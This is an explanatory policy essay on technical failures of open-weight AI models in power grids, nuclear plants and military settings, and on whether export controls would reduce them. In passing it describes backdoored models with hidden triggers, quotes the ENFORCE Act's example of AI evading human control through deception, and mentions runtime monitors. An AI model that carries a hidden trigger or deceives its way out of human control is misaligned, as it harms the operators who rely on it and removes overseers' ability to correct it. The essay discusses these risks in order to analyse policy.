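# Technical failures of open AI models in critical infrastructure and military use, and what export controls can do about them

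## Open models, technical failure and export controls explained

An open-weight AI model, or open model, is one whose developer publishes its trained parameters, so that anyone with enough computing power can download, alter and run it. Examples include Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma, OpenAI's gpt-oss and the models of the Chinese company DeepSeek. Power companies, nuclear operators and armed forces use open models, often because their data must stay on their premises. A model's mistakes in these settings can do serious harm. Governments, especially the US government, use export controls to keep sensitive technology from particular foreign users, and some people want to extend those controls to open models. It is far from obvious that this would prevent any mistakes.

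### What a downloaded model is

A language model is a very long calculation. Software turns the user's text into numbers, multiplies and adds them through many layers, and produces a probability for each fragment of text that could come next. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. The weights, or parameters, are the numbers by which the layers multiply. Training adjusts them until the predictions fit the training text, and they are then stored in a file. Publishing the file lets outsiders run and test the model, but they can't look up why it gave a particular answer, because the file contains no list of rules that an engineer could read.

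A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes when each parameter is stored at 16 bits, which is more than a single ordinary graphics card can hold. Storing each parameter at 4 bits reduces this to 35 gigabytes. This technique, called quantisation, makes the model cheaper to run but less precise. Engineers can also fine-tune a model, which means training it further on a smaller set of data to suit it to a task. One popular method adds small matrices to the existing layers and leaves the original weights unchanged, so a small team can afford it.

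A hosted model stays on its provider's servers, and customers reach it over a network. The practical differences come down to who controls what.

| | Downloaded open model | Hosted model |
|---|---|---|
| Who sees inputs and outputs | The operator alone, unless it shares its logs | The operator and, in most arrangements, the provider |
| Who can change the model | The operator, and anyone who passes on an altered copy | The provider; customers only within the options it offers |
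| Who updates it | The operator, if it learns of a new version and installs it | The provider, sometimes at a time the customer did not choose |
| Who can withdraw it | Nobody, once copies are in circulation | The provider, for one customer or for all |

A provider that finds a dangerous fault in a hosted model can fix it for every user the same day, while the developer of an open model can only publish a better version and hope that people switch. But this also means the developer can't change a version that a plant engineer has spent six months testing and wants to keep.

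A provider can also install a closed model inside a government's own network and keep control of it by contract, an arrangement between hosting the model itself and releasing it for download. OpenAI has promised that its agreement with the US Defense Department will keep security-cleared engineers and safety researchers involved, support that does not come with a downloaded model.

### Error, misuse and attack

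Suppose a fault has cut a district off from the regional electricity network. A dispatcher asks an AI assistant for a switching instruction, an ordered list of breakers to open and close to restore power. One step on the list would send current into a line where a repair crew is working.

The harm is a technical failure if nobody meant it and the model made a mistake, such as confusing two breakers with similar labels. It is misuse if the dispatcher wanted the damage and asked for a sequence that would cause it, because the model then did what its user intended. It is an attack if an intruder had deleted the crew's maintenance order from the records that the assistant reads, so that the model worked correctly from false data for an honest dispatcher.

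The instruction on the screen is the same in all of these cases, but the remedies differ greatly. Keeping models away from hostile people targets misuse directly, but it helps an honest dispatcher with a faulty assistant only if it also keeps that assistant out of the control room or leads the utility to choose a better one. It could also lead the utility to choose a worse one. The categories sometimes overlap. For example, before the utility downloads a model, someone can train it to respond to a hidden trigger, or backdoor, which is an input pattern that makes the model behave differently than it does in ordinary tests. To the utility, the result would look like a random error.

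The control room is a high-stakes setting, a use in which one wrong output can cost lives, cut an essential service or escalate a conflict. The risk depends largely on how closely the model is connected to operational technology, the computers and controllers that run physical processes such as grids, water works and factories. Similar assistants already exist. China Daily (2025) described a dispatcher at State Grid's Jiaxing company handling a tripping fault using Qihang, a system that raises alerts, supervises remote operations and generates tickets at a click. The article does not identify the underlying model, so it can't be used as evidence that control rooms use open models.

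### How an export control works

An export control requires a government licence before a listed item, or an item for a listed user or use, goes to a foreign person or place. The main US rules for civilian and dual-use items are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs. An exporter has to determine whether the item is on the control list, which country it is going to, who will receive it, and what the recipient will do with it. Any of these can make a licence necessary. Even an ordinary item may need one if the buyer is on a list of restricted parties, or if the exporter knows that the item will end up in a missile programme. A chip maker can usually make these checks because it has a contract and a delivery address. A developer who posts model weights on a public website has no customer to check. The EAR also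 generally do not cover technology and software that anyone can freely obtain, which is known as the published exclusion.

The copyright licence attached to a downloaded model is a private contract with the developer, not an export licence. *On-Premise AI Solutions for Nordic Nuclear Applications* (Sütfeld and Thore, 2025) notes that Meta's licence for Llama 2 forbids military use and use in "nuclear industries or applications". It found such bans to be rare, and the common MIT and Apache 2.0 licences have none. OpenAI released its gpt-oss models under Apache 2.0 with a usage policy, according to its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Where bans exist, they have not achieved much. *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (Cheung, 2024) calls Meta's terms "paper tigers" because researchers tied to the Chinese armed forces used Llama anyway.

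### Military users

Public evidence about who uses open models varies widely in strength. A research paper shows that someone built and tested a system, and a procurement notice shows that a buyer wants one. Showing that people rely on a system at work requires a statement from the operator or good reporting, and even these seldom include how often it fails.

The Chinese military work on Llama is nearly all research, and none of the projects described here is a fielded system. RSIS's *ChatBIT and the Militarisation of Open-Source AI* (2025) reports that researchers affiliated with the People's Liberation Army (PLA) unveiled the best-known product, ChatBIT, in June 2024. They fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter Llama model for intelligence analysis and military question-answering. According to Cheung, it beat Vicuna-13B, another Llama derivative, on two standard text scores in their tests and,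 unlike Vicuna, correctly described the US Army Research Laboratory. Both scores measure how much an answer's wording overlaps with a reference text, which is weak evidence that the answer is true. Other papers studied uses closer to combat. Researchers at the aviation group AVIC had Llama 2 set the parameters for jamming enemy radar in a simulation, while smaller learning programs made the split-second adjustments, and the combination raised the reward score by roughly 25 to 31 percent. A team at the arms maker NORINCO, which is under US sanctions, explored using Llama 2 to control simulated troops in training exercises.

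The evidence on DeepSeek goes further. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025) identifies dozens of documents over six months on the PLA's procurement platform in which the PLA sought tools built on DeepSeek's models. These are a small share of the platform's roughly 25,000 notices a day, though the platform covers only what the PLA chooses to advertise. The paper also reports pilots and one clear case of working use: a senior figure at AVIC's Shenyang aircraft design institute said in 2025 that his team was using DeepSeek in its research. Some Chinese military experts are worried about technical failure in the sense used above. They complain that DeepSeek's V3 model sometimes produces unstable tactical outputs, "such as over-aggressive target assignments", and that the tests so far have been too small to support firm conclusions.

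More use is confirmed on the American side, but with less detail about the tasks. The Air Force Research Laboratory ran open-source models on its own servers in an experiment called NIPRGPT, according to a report carried by Nordot. Meta changed its policy in November 2024 to let US agencies and defence contractors use Llama for cybersecurity and intelligence. The Army has a general-purpose platform for soldiers and civilian staff. The U.S. Army's *Army launches Army Enterprise LLM Workspace* lists Mistral and "several open-source LLMs" among the platform's models, alongside closed ones from OpenAI and Google. The announcement, which the platform itself wrote according to the headline, also lists "LLM3A.3.3", presumably Llama 3.3.

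Open models have had their clearest advantage on isolated networks. An air-gapped server has no connection to the internet, so it can't use a model that runs only on its provider's machines. OpenAI released gpt-oss, in versions of about 120 and 20 billion parameters, on 5 August 2025, and by November WIRED was reporting on the military's response. CSET's *OpenAI's Open-Weight Models Are Coming to the US Military* (2025) summarises the article as describing "significant interest" from the armed forces and contractors in secure, offline systems, which is some way short of deployment. According to a digest of the same article on Briefly, the contractor Lilt had relied on Llama and Gemma because OpenAI's models were then available only online.

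That advantage has since narrowed, at least for the largest customer. On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to put commercial AI on its secret and most highly classified networks. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) quotes the department's technology chief, Emil Michael, describing open source as "a new effort here at the department". DW notes that one of the eight, the startup Reflection, makes open-source models. The Pentagon gave no starting dates. Senator Warren's office complained in its July *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) that the department had told neither Congress nor the public how it uses these tools. For unclassified work, the main portal offers ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, according to Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026). Open models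 are thus one part of American military AI, and probably not the largest, but contractors with offline servers and drones that lose their link still have few alternatives to locally stored weights.

### Power companies and nuclear plants

The largest wave of adoption by infrastructure operators came in China in February 2025, within weeks of the release of DeepSeek's R1 model. China Southern Power Grid announced on 12 February that it had installed DeepSeek locally (Xiao, *China's state energy actors embrace DeepSeek AI to accelerate digital transformation*). The generating company Huaneng followed on 15 February with several versions, ranging from 70 billion parameters to the full 671 billion. Solarbe's *五大发电集团接入DeepSeek* (2025), a Chinese trade report, reports that Huaneng's staff could use it to answer questions, draft and proofread official documents, and help with research. Links to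 industrial temperature control, in which the assistant would suggest settings, were still in development. Longyuan Power, a wind and solar operator, put R1 on its internal network and uses it for tasks such as writing inspection work orders for solar sites.

These company announcements date from a time when connecting to DeepSeek was good publicity, and they are decent evidence only that it was installed. "Connected to DeepSeek" can mean a local copy or a service over the network, and only some of the companies specify which. The chairman of China National Nuclear Power, for example, said in March 2025 that two in-house language models were now connected to DeepSeek and that efficiency in data analysis and question-answering had risen by 40 to 50 percent. *中国核电董事长卢铁忠:核能+算力大有可为* (刘 and 许, 2025) reports that figure without explaining how it was measured. Xiao also writes that China Southern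 Power Grid has used DeepSeek to optimise dispatch. That fits poorly with an expert's comment to Dialogue Earth that a grid which puts reliability first cannot make full use of AI for dispatch and mostly uses it to assist decisions, partly because the law does not settle who is responsible for the AI's errors.

In the United States the clearest case is Diablo Canyon, California's last working nuclear plant. Its operator, PG&E, adopted a document search system from the startup Atomic Canyon in November 2024, and Tech Brew's *California nuclear power plant taps generative AI in industry first* (2024) describes its use as office work. The system runs on Atomic Canyon's FERMI models, which are open-source according to both World Nuclear News' *AI solution deployed at Diablo Canyon* and Oak Ridge National Laboratory, where the company developed them. PG&E expects searches that took hours to take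 seconds. Atomic Canyon also built the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant, which industry bodies opened to their member plants across the country in August 2026. Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026) lists Constellation, the biggest US nuclear operator, among its users but does not report whether the models are open. A troubleshooting tool is also planned, and its use would be much closer to the reactor than document search is. Austin (2026), in *Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) Pilot Project*, describes its purpose as "AI-assisted plans for degraded components or system conditions".

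Interviews with Nordic nuclear operators best show why a plant would want an open model. Sütfeld and Thore spoke to staff at the four companies that run the five nuclear plants in Sweden and Finland. Servers had to be on company premises in every case, and virtually every use the companies had in mind involved classified documents, which ruled out closed models reached through the cloud. One operator was testing a small open model offline and found that it could handle only a few documents at a time. Two plants were evaluating Microsoft's Copilot, a hosted product, and at least one of them could use it only on public data. The project excluded safety-critical uses from the start, and some interviewees were sceptical of them, partly because staff who supervise an automated system tend to stop checking it.

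Most of the confirmed uses involve documents. A wrong answer from a search tool can still end up in a maintenance procedure, but a person has several chances to catch it first. Most uses that would be high-stakes in the strict sense are in development, in simulation or on order.

### Where the positions part

Cheung concludes from ChatBIT that open releases need stronger oversight, and people who want to restrict access to weights often start from similar cases. They worry mainly that a rival's army will deliberately use the model. The claim that restriction would also reduce technical failures is separate and needs its own evidence. The Nordic operators' reasoning favors open weights. If the data cannot leave the site, the model has to run there, and the operator can then test it for as long as it likes. Others object to the technology regardless of who holds the weights. In *Fission for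 Algorithms*, Guerra and Khlaaf (2025) describe the risks of generative AI for nuclear safety and warn against using it for licensing. Such critics want general-purpose models to meet the standard for other safety equipment, where engineers assign each safety function a safety integrity level, which is a range of tolerable dangerous-failure rates.

Much of the disagreement is about facts, such as whether open models fail in ways that hosted ones do not, perhaps because quantisation or fine-tuning has damaged them or because a fix never reached the copy in use. People also disagree about how often current models of either kind get infrastructure and military tasks wrong, and whether a runtime monitor (a separate, simpler mechanism that blocks actions outside set limits) would catch the errors that matter. The answers could change as open models approach the frontier, the level of the strongest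 models at a given date. It is also unclear how many deployments an American export control could affect, since Huaneng runs a Chinese model in China and Diablo Canyon is in California, so neither case involves exporting an American model.

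## The case for restricting who can obtain the models

American officials, legislators and defence analysts have made the most developed arguments for restricting access to AI models. Nearly all their arguments concern what China could do with a model that works. They fear misuse and, above all, a rival army catching up. They say little about technical failure, though their arguments can be stretched to cover it.

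### The national security argument

The fullest official case for restricting access is "Geopolitical Considerations", a chapter of a 2024 report by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department. NTIA first argues that a Chinese lab that downloads an American model saves the cost of training one, can spend the savings on products or talent, and learns from the model's design. Armed forces could also adapt the weights for target recognition, signal jamming or drone swarms without the American developer knowing. Open models suit them because they are cheap and run where networks are poor. NTIA also saw a conflict with the controls on advanced chips, which aim to make it hard for China to train powerful models, because a published model has already been trained.

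NTIA hedged all this heavily. It called the added risk from open models to military research unknown, and noted that state-linked hackers had used ChatGPT, a hosted product. The wider report made recommendations that "embrace openness", according to Just Security's *The United States Must Win The Global Open Source AI Race*. One of the report's premises is also out of date. NTIA wrote in 2024 that many American open models were more advanced than most closed models from other countries, but Just Security's essay, written not long afterwards, described numerous Chinese models that matched or beat American ones.

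Representative Michael McCaul, then chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the ENFORCE Act in May 2024 to close what he called a loophole in BIS's powers. BIS could stop a shipment of chips but had no clear authority over the export of AI systems. McCaul compared AI to the Manhattan Project and warned that American companies could inadvertently strengthen China's military. The committee approved the bill 43 to 3, according to its *Chairman McCaul's ENFORCE Act Passes Out of Committee with Broad Bipartisan Support* (2024).

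McCaul also told the committee that the bill would allow controls on closed systems without affecting open-source models. The U.S. Congress' *ENFORCE Act* (2024) contains no such exception. It counts model weights as part of an AI system and covers systems that "could foreseeably be modified" to do dangerous things, even if they have safeguards. That description fits capable open models. In November 2024, after Reuters reported the PLA-linked work on Llama, McCaul called the bill necessary to "keep American AI out of China's hands". According to Just Security, the bill could effectively stop American developers from publishing weights at all.

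The ENFORCE Act gives three examples of dangerous capabilities. Two are plain misuse: helping people make weapons of mass destruction and automating cyberattacks. The third is evading human control "through means of deception or obfuscation", which could hurt an operator who meant no harm. This example comes closest to technical failure, but it still differs from an assistant confusing two breakers, which involves no deception. That Congress ended without passing the bill.

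Senator Josh Hawley went much further in January 2025, days after DeepSeek released R1. The U.S. Senate's *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* (2025) would ban the export of AI technology to China and the import of Chinese AI technology, starting 180 days after enactment, with criminal penalties. Its definition of AI covers any process that uses computation to "make or aid decisions", which seems to include spreadsheets. Hawley argued in his office's *Hawley Introduces Legislation to Decouple American AI Development from Communist China* (2025) that money and data flowing into Chinese AI would "ultimately be used against the United States". Gupta and Reddie (2025), in *The Hawley Act Threatens AI Innovation*, replied that the bill risked damaging the American lead it was supposed to protect. Hawley is the only sponsor, and LegiScan's *Bill Texts*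 (2025) lists no progress beyond referral to the Judiciary Committee. The import ban would keep Chinese models out of American power plants whether or not they were reliable.

The most confident advocates defend controls on chips. *Why Export Controls Work* (2025), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, argues that controls can work even if some chips are smuggled. Training a large model takes many matching chips running together for weeks, and smugglers deliver small, irregular batches without warranties. Chinese firms therefore use weaker domestic chips, which raises their costs and slows military uses such as target recognition. On this view, controls succeed if they delay China, even if it eventually catches up.

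### Stretching the case to cover errors

None of this shows that restriction would stop an honest operator's model from making a mistake. A supporter could argue, though, that rival forces with fewer capable models will deploy fewer of them, so fewer can fail in use. They could add that delay gives engineers time to learn how to test models before armies and utilities depend on them, and that governments can make safeguards a condition of any export licence they grant.

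Whether fewer deployments mean fewer serious errors depends partly on how error-prone the substitute models are. The number of serious errors in a year is the number of deployments, times the decisions each one handles, times the share of those decisions that go badly wrong. Suppose an army would have put a good model in 100 command posts, but export controls lead it to put a substitute in only 70. Total errors then fall only if the substitute's error rate is less than about 1.43 times (100/70) the original model's. If the substitute errs twice as often, the army makes 40 percent more mistakes than it would have without the controls. These figures are invented, and an advocate of controls needs real estimates of how many deployments they prevent and how much worse the replacement is.

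China's experience with Llama suggests that restrictions may barely reduce the number of deployments. PLA-linked researchers built on Llama, and then DeepSeek gave the PLA a strong domestic model to request instead. Withholding Llama might have delayed some research papers, but it probably would not have kept a model out of a Chinese command post in 2026. Restrictions have a better chance of working while rivals can't match the restricted models.

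Cold War export controls give a rough idea of how long restrictions might delay a rival. *Hard Then, Harder Now*, a study in the Texas National Security Review, examines CoCom, the committee through which the United States and its allies kept advanced technology from the Soviet bloc. In 1978, Maurice Mountain, who directed the Pentagon's export controls, estimated that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of about two to five years. Shortly afterwards, the CIA revealed that weak enforcement had let the Soviets catch up faster than expected in military uses of integrated circuits. In the most notorious breach, a Japanese and a Norwegian firm sold the Soviet Union advanced milling machinery, and American analysts later found unusually quiet propellers on Soviet submarines. The study attributes much of the Soviet lag to an economy that could not absorb the technology it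 obtained. China absorbs technology well, so the same controls would probably delay it for less time.

Even a useful delay reduces errors only if somebody uses the time for testing. FDD says the United States should use it to expand allied supply, tighten enforcement and "deploy U.S. AI faster than China can deploy its models". It does not mention testing, and a race to deploy leaves less time for it. A rival that thinks it is behind also has a reason to cut its own tests short. Delay could still be worthwhile if governments tied it to a serious testing programme, but they could fund that programme without export controls.

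Conditional licences are the most promising of the three ideas. The ENFORCE Act would have let the president require a licence for exporting a covered system and for helping to install, operate or maintain one. Officials could have used that power to demand test results on the customer's actual task, a runtime monitor, and reports of serious errors. These conditions would suit a hosted model, or one that a provider installs and services under contract. For a model whose weights will be published, a government could at most demand tests before release.

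The condition also doesn't reach the users Washington worries about most, because an army that is refused a licence has no condition to meet. In April 2026 Congressman Michael McCaul was promoting a bill that would set a "presumption of denial" for sensitive technology, according to his office's *McCaul Advocates Stronger Export Controls* (2026). The condition would instead apply to friendly utilities and allied forces, whose own governments could impose the same safeguards directly.

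### A rival with a worse model

FDD says one effect of the controls is that Chinese substitutes for American chips cap "model size and reliability". For anyone worried about accidents, this is the main objection to the policy. A rival that can't get a reliable model may field an unreliable one, and if that model is used for missile warning or targeting, its errors endanger everyone.

The danger does not depend on AI. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite warning system reported five American missiles in flight. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, correctly judged it a false alarm, apparently triggered by sunlight on high clouds. There is no good reason to blame CoCom's export controls for this. American warning systems had access to the best parts available and still produced false alarms, including one in 1980 that engineers traced to a faulty chip. But the United States clearly had an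 interest in Soviet equipment working properly.

Supporters of restrictions can answer that officers who know their model is poor will keep it away from important decisions, while a better model would tempt them to hand over more. This argument has some merit, since the Chinese experts who complained about DeepSeek's over-aggressive target assignments had noticed the problem. The worst case is probably a model that is good enough to win its users' trust but still fails occasionally in ways they don't expect, and an export control could make a rival either more or less likely to end up with one. I would not base a policy on commanders staying cautious if they feel they are losing a race.

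Nuclear weapons provide the closest precedent for helping a rival to be safe. A permissive action link (PAL) is a lock inside a nuclear weapon that prevents anyone from arming it without the right code. In 1962, President Kennedy ordered PALs for American weapons in Europe. That December, John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described the idea in a public speech, partly so that the Soviet Union would adopt it, since a Soviet weapon in the hands of a rogue officer would have threatened Americans too.

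The United States was later more reluctant to share PALs. In the 1990s the Clinton administration refused a Chinese request for the technology because it feared revealing too much about American warhead design. The New York Times reported in 2007 that the United States had spent almost $100 million after 2001 helping Pakistan secure its arsenal. Officials debated sharing PALs as well but decided against it. Pakistanis also suspected that an American device might contain a secret "kill switch". An army offered a rival's model weights would similarly worry about hidden triggers. Another argument against sharing PALs was that a government with better locks may feel freer to disperse its weapons or keep them on alert.

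In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that whether such transfers succeed depends on how complex the safeguard is. The donor can explain the idea behind a simple safeguard in a speech or a general briefing. A complex one requires know-how that engineers pass on by working together, which takes trust and can expose the donor's secrets.

The analogy with AI holds only in part. PALs guard against unauthorised use, which is closer to misuse than to malfunction. More importantly, a lock can make a warhead safer without making it more destructive, whereas a targeting model that misidentifies fewer ships is a better weapon. No American government will give the PLA such a model to improve safety. But some safeguards can be shared without the model, including test methods, designs for runtime monitors and reports of how systems failed. The United States could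 publish all of these while withholding its best weights. Ding's argument suggests that general methods would be easy to share but that help with a particular command system would not, since both armies would have to show each other how their systems work. A rival could also use good tests to improve its weapons, but that seems a risk worth taking for fewer false alarms.

### Promises about human control

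The United States and China have so far agreed on principles and ways of talking to each other. On 16 November 2024 President Biden and President Xi "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said in the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024) that the two countries had never made this statement before.

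Contacts resumed under President Trump. After his visit to China in May 2026, the Chinese Foreign Ministry announced that the leaders had agreed to a government dialogue on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). During Xi's visit to Washington in September, the two countries agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the leaders agreed in Shenzhen in November that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government has explained how the understanding will work (Udinmwen,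 *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, classes the September arrangements as confidence-building measures rather than arms control, because they have no means of enforcement or verification. Such measures are voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other. They could still help when technology fails. If an automated system does something alarming, its owner can use a working channel to explain the malfunction before the other side reacts. The pledges of human control help less, because a person who makes a decision based on a false warning still meets their requirement.

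These talks also weaken a common objection to export controls, that they make safety cooperation impossible. The Commerce Department tightened its limits on chips for China in the same week as the Shenzhen meeting, including chips that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres, and the leaders still reached their understanding. But sharing test results or details of failures would require much more trust than agreeing on a sentence about human control, and the controls might well hinder that sharing.

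### Where the users go

Restriction may also move AI use to places with less oversight. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, argues that people who lose access to a model turn to informal copies, smuggled hardware or providers in countries with looser rules. Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, thinks restriction works better alongside a governed alternative, such as a monitored cloud service at a subsidised price. Gomes would prefer to leave the weights open and build the checks into the chips, which would keep verifiable records of what runs on them.

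The evidence for this displacement is suggestive but mostly indirect. The US Justice Department broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. In a Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69 percent of organisations suspected or had evidence that staff were using prohibited public AI tools. People clearly evade chip controls and office bans, but neither finding shows that users who lost one model switched to another that made more mistakes. Gomes's table of threats covers the removal of safeguards, the copying of models, covert deployment, sanctions evasion and large-scale misuse. Gomes is a critic of restriction but, like its advocates, leaves out honest error.

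Chinese commentators believe that more curbs will only push their companies towards self-sufficiency, according to Asia Times (2026). Supporters of restrictions have a decent reply, which is that Beijing has been investing heavily in its own chip industry since 2014, years before the controls, as FDD points out. Restrictions would also sacrifice little oversight, because there is not much oversight of model weights once they have been downloaded.

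FDD's defence of leaky controls applies to chips but not to models. Smuggled chips arrive in irregular batches that are hard to combine into a large system. A leaked copy of a weights file works as well as the original and can be copied again at almost no cost. A control on weights therefore has to work before the first release to have much effect.

The reply is also weaker for countries that are nobody's military rival. Gomes cites a finding that only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and that only 30 of those offer the graphics chips that AI models need. A grid operator elsewhere often has to choose between a small model on its own servers and a service abroad. Without American weights it would probably download Chinese ones, and China has been seeking such customers. It formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly in the Global South, at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026.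 The Chinese model might be just as reliable, but the operator would have fewer models to test. A subsidised cloud service would suit some of these operators well, but it would be no use to a plant that must keep its data on site or a control room that has to keep working when the connection fails.

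## The case for running open models in high-stakes settings

Supporters of open models often point to a control room that has to keep working when its connection fails. They argue that an operator who holds the weights can test the exact model in use, keep that version, run it offline, adapt it to local equipment and choose who maintains it. Each of these could prevent a technical failure. But supporters also care about cost and competition, and many have a commercial interest in the argument.

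The most detailed case for military use of open models is *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate*, which Masao Dahlgren wrote in 2024 for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Dahlgren relied on interviews and two private roundtables, whose participants included AI and defence companies, and called the evidence preliminary. The Omidyar Network, a philanthropic group, helped fund the work.

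The industry made its case in a joint statement of 24 July 2026, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which more than 270 companies and organisations have signed. The signatories include Nvidia and AMD, which sell chips that run downloaded models; Microsoft and Amazon, which rent out servers; Meta and Mistral, which publish models; Palantir, which sells software to the armed forces; and Siemens, which makes industrial control equipment. Apparently no electric utility signed. Anthropic, whose business is hosted models, did not sign either, although SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) reports that it also opposes blanket bans.

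The Business Software Alliance (BSA), a trade group, urged lawmakers in December to preserve access to open models (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). Its chief executive had given the group's reasons in August in *Supporting Choice in the AI Model Ecosystem* (BSA, 2026). BSA's members build products on both open and closed models and would pay more if the open ones disappeared.

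These interests don't make the argument wrong, but neither the companies nor CSIS describes an accident that open weights prevented, so the case depends on how plausible the mechanisms are.

### How holding the weights could prevent errors

When an assistant confuses two breakers with similar labels, an engineer who has the weights can rerun the request on the same model, see how much probability it gave to each breaker, and vary the labels a few thousand times to find out which ones cause errors. A specialist can also record the numbers passing through the layers, or switch off parts of the model, to find where the confusion arises. CSIS argues that diagnosing a failure in detail often requires this access. A customer of a hosted model can also repeat the request, but the provider may have changed the model since then and decides how much of its internal workings customers can see.

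Test results are most useful if the model doesn't change afterward. If a utility tries 3,000 representative switching tasks and finds no errors, it can be about 95 percent confident that the error rate is below 1 in 1,000, because a model with that error rate would pass all 3,000 only about 5 percent of the time. The result holds only for the version the utility tested. An update may make a model better on average but worse at the task the utility depends on, and CSIS notes that the performance of closed models has drifted over time. Some providers let customers stay on a dated version, which solves the problem until the provider retires that version.

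To keep a system fixed, the utility has to freeze the software that runs the model, the numerical precision, and the instructions and documents it feeds in, as well as keep the weights file. The hardware also matters a little, because different chips may add the same numbers in a different order, and the tiny rounding differences occasionally change which word comes next.

A model that runs offline doesn't depend on a communications link, which tends to fail at a bad time. A storm that brings down power lines can also cut the link, just when the dispatcher most needs help. A local model keeps working as long as the control room has power.

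Fine-tuning a model on local data should help most where its original training data did not cover the equipment. Plants have their own abbreviations, and a model fine-tuned on a plant's manuals and old work orders is less likely to misinterpret them. Armed forces would have to repeat the fine-tuning as conditions change. Fine-tuning can also introduce new faults, so the adapted model needs its own tests.

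An army with the weights of a faulty model could hire a second contractor if the first one couldn't fix it. CSIS compares weights to the technical data that mechanics need to maintain an aircraft. When the US Army bought its Future Long-Range Assault Aircraft, a programme worth nearly $70 billion, it turned down a bid that was $3.6 billion cheaper and chose a company that offered full access to this data.

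Microsoft and the other signatories also warn that a few closed models create "single points of failure". This concern is fair, and it applies to open models too. If every utility in a country downloads the same popular model, they all get the same faults. A utility could run two different models and have a person check whenever they disagree, though models trained on similar internet text will make some of the same mistakes.

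### When the service stops

An AI system that gives no answer can do as much harm as one that gives a wrong answer. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), a directive on military and intelligence AI, defines reliability as a system's ability "to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions". An assistant that suddenly becomes unavailable is unreliable by that definition, whatever the reason, so its loss can be a technical failure even though the model gave no wrong answer.

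The harm from losing a model depends on the task. If a nuclear plant loses its document search, staff go back to a slower way of searching. If an assistant stops halfway through a switching sequence, some breakers are open and others closed, and the dispatcher may have no clear record of what should come next.

Hosted models carry an extra risk, according to Woodward and Rogoyski's *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), because they work only while the network link and the provider's servers are running, the customer's account is active, and the provider is legally allowed to serve that customer. The legal condition failed in June 2026, when a US export order led Anthropic to withdraw two models worldwide. Businesses that had built the models into their work had to stop mid-task. Customers who used them through the big cloud platforms lost access too, because the legal duty fell on the developer,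 not the platforms. Few customers had any remedy in their contracts. Ordinary continuity plans did not cover the case either, because they assume that the provider is trying to restore the service and is allowed to.

An operator with the weights on its own servers does not depend on any of this. It still needs electricity, working hardware and people who know the system. Any of these can fail, but the operator can buy spares and practise repairs. Woodward and Rogoyski call open models a hedge "that no producer government can switch off". The hedge covers only the version the operator already has. They note reports that the United States was considering restrictions on Chinese open models, and advise operators to store the weights themselves instead of relying on a website to keep offering them.

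In March 2026, the Pentagon began removing Claude from its classified networks after a dispute with Anthropic over limits on how the military could use it. The Pentagon allowed six months for the removal, but according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, retraining the people who relied on Claude would probably take much longer. Because the Pentagon itself ended the service, a copy of the weights alone would not have prevented the disruption. Grogan (2026) argues in *The End of the Foundation Model Era* that the dispute would never have arisen if the government had held the weights, because there would have been no vendor policy to dispute. This slightly overstates the case, since some open models come with usage terms, even if they are hard to enforce.

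Using several vendors or adding contract terms can also protect against losing a service. The defence contractor Lockheed Martin expected "minimal impacts" from Claude's removal because none of its work depended on a single model vendor, according to Fortune's *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). The presidential directive tells agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can disable or materially change a system that American forces depend on without the government's approval. Such clauses should work reasonably well for the Pentagon, whose government makes the export rules. A Finnish grid company could put the same clause in its contract, but an American supplier would still have to obey an order from Washington.

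Adding suppliers helps only if they don't fail together. If two services are each down 1 percent of the time and their failures are unrelated, both will be down at once 0.01 percent of the time. But one order to two American companies would cut off both services. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore recommend at least two suppliers, preferably from different countries, with an open model as a fallback. They also recommend that operators rehearse the switch regularly.

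Woodward and Rogoyski admit that they are generalising from a single episode, and access to the more widely used of the two models returned within three weeks. They reply that governments tend to reuse a power once they have shown that it works. They also point out that Europe decided it needed Galileo even though the United States had never cut off its allies' access to GPS. A utility probably loses service more often to ordinary network and server faults than to government orders, but a local copy of the model protects against both.

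### How much an operator can inspect

A utility can see from the weights what a model computes, but not what data it was trained on. ComplexDiscovery's *Open Weights, Open Questions* notes that open-weight releases withhold some or all of the training recipe. This makes test results harder to interpret. If the test questions were in the training data, the model may have memorised the answers, and a good score would show little about how it handles a new fault. The utility also can't check whether the training data covered its type of equipment, or whether someone planted a hidden trigger.

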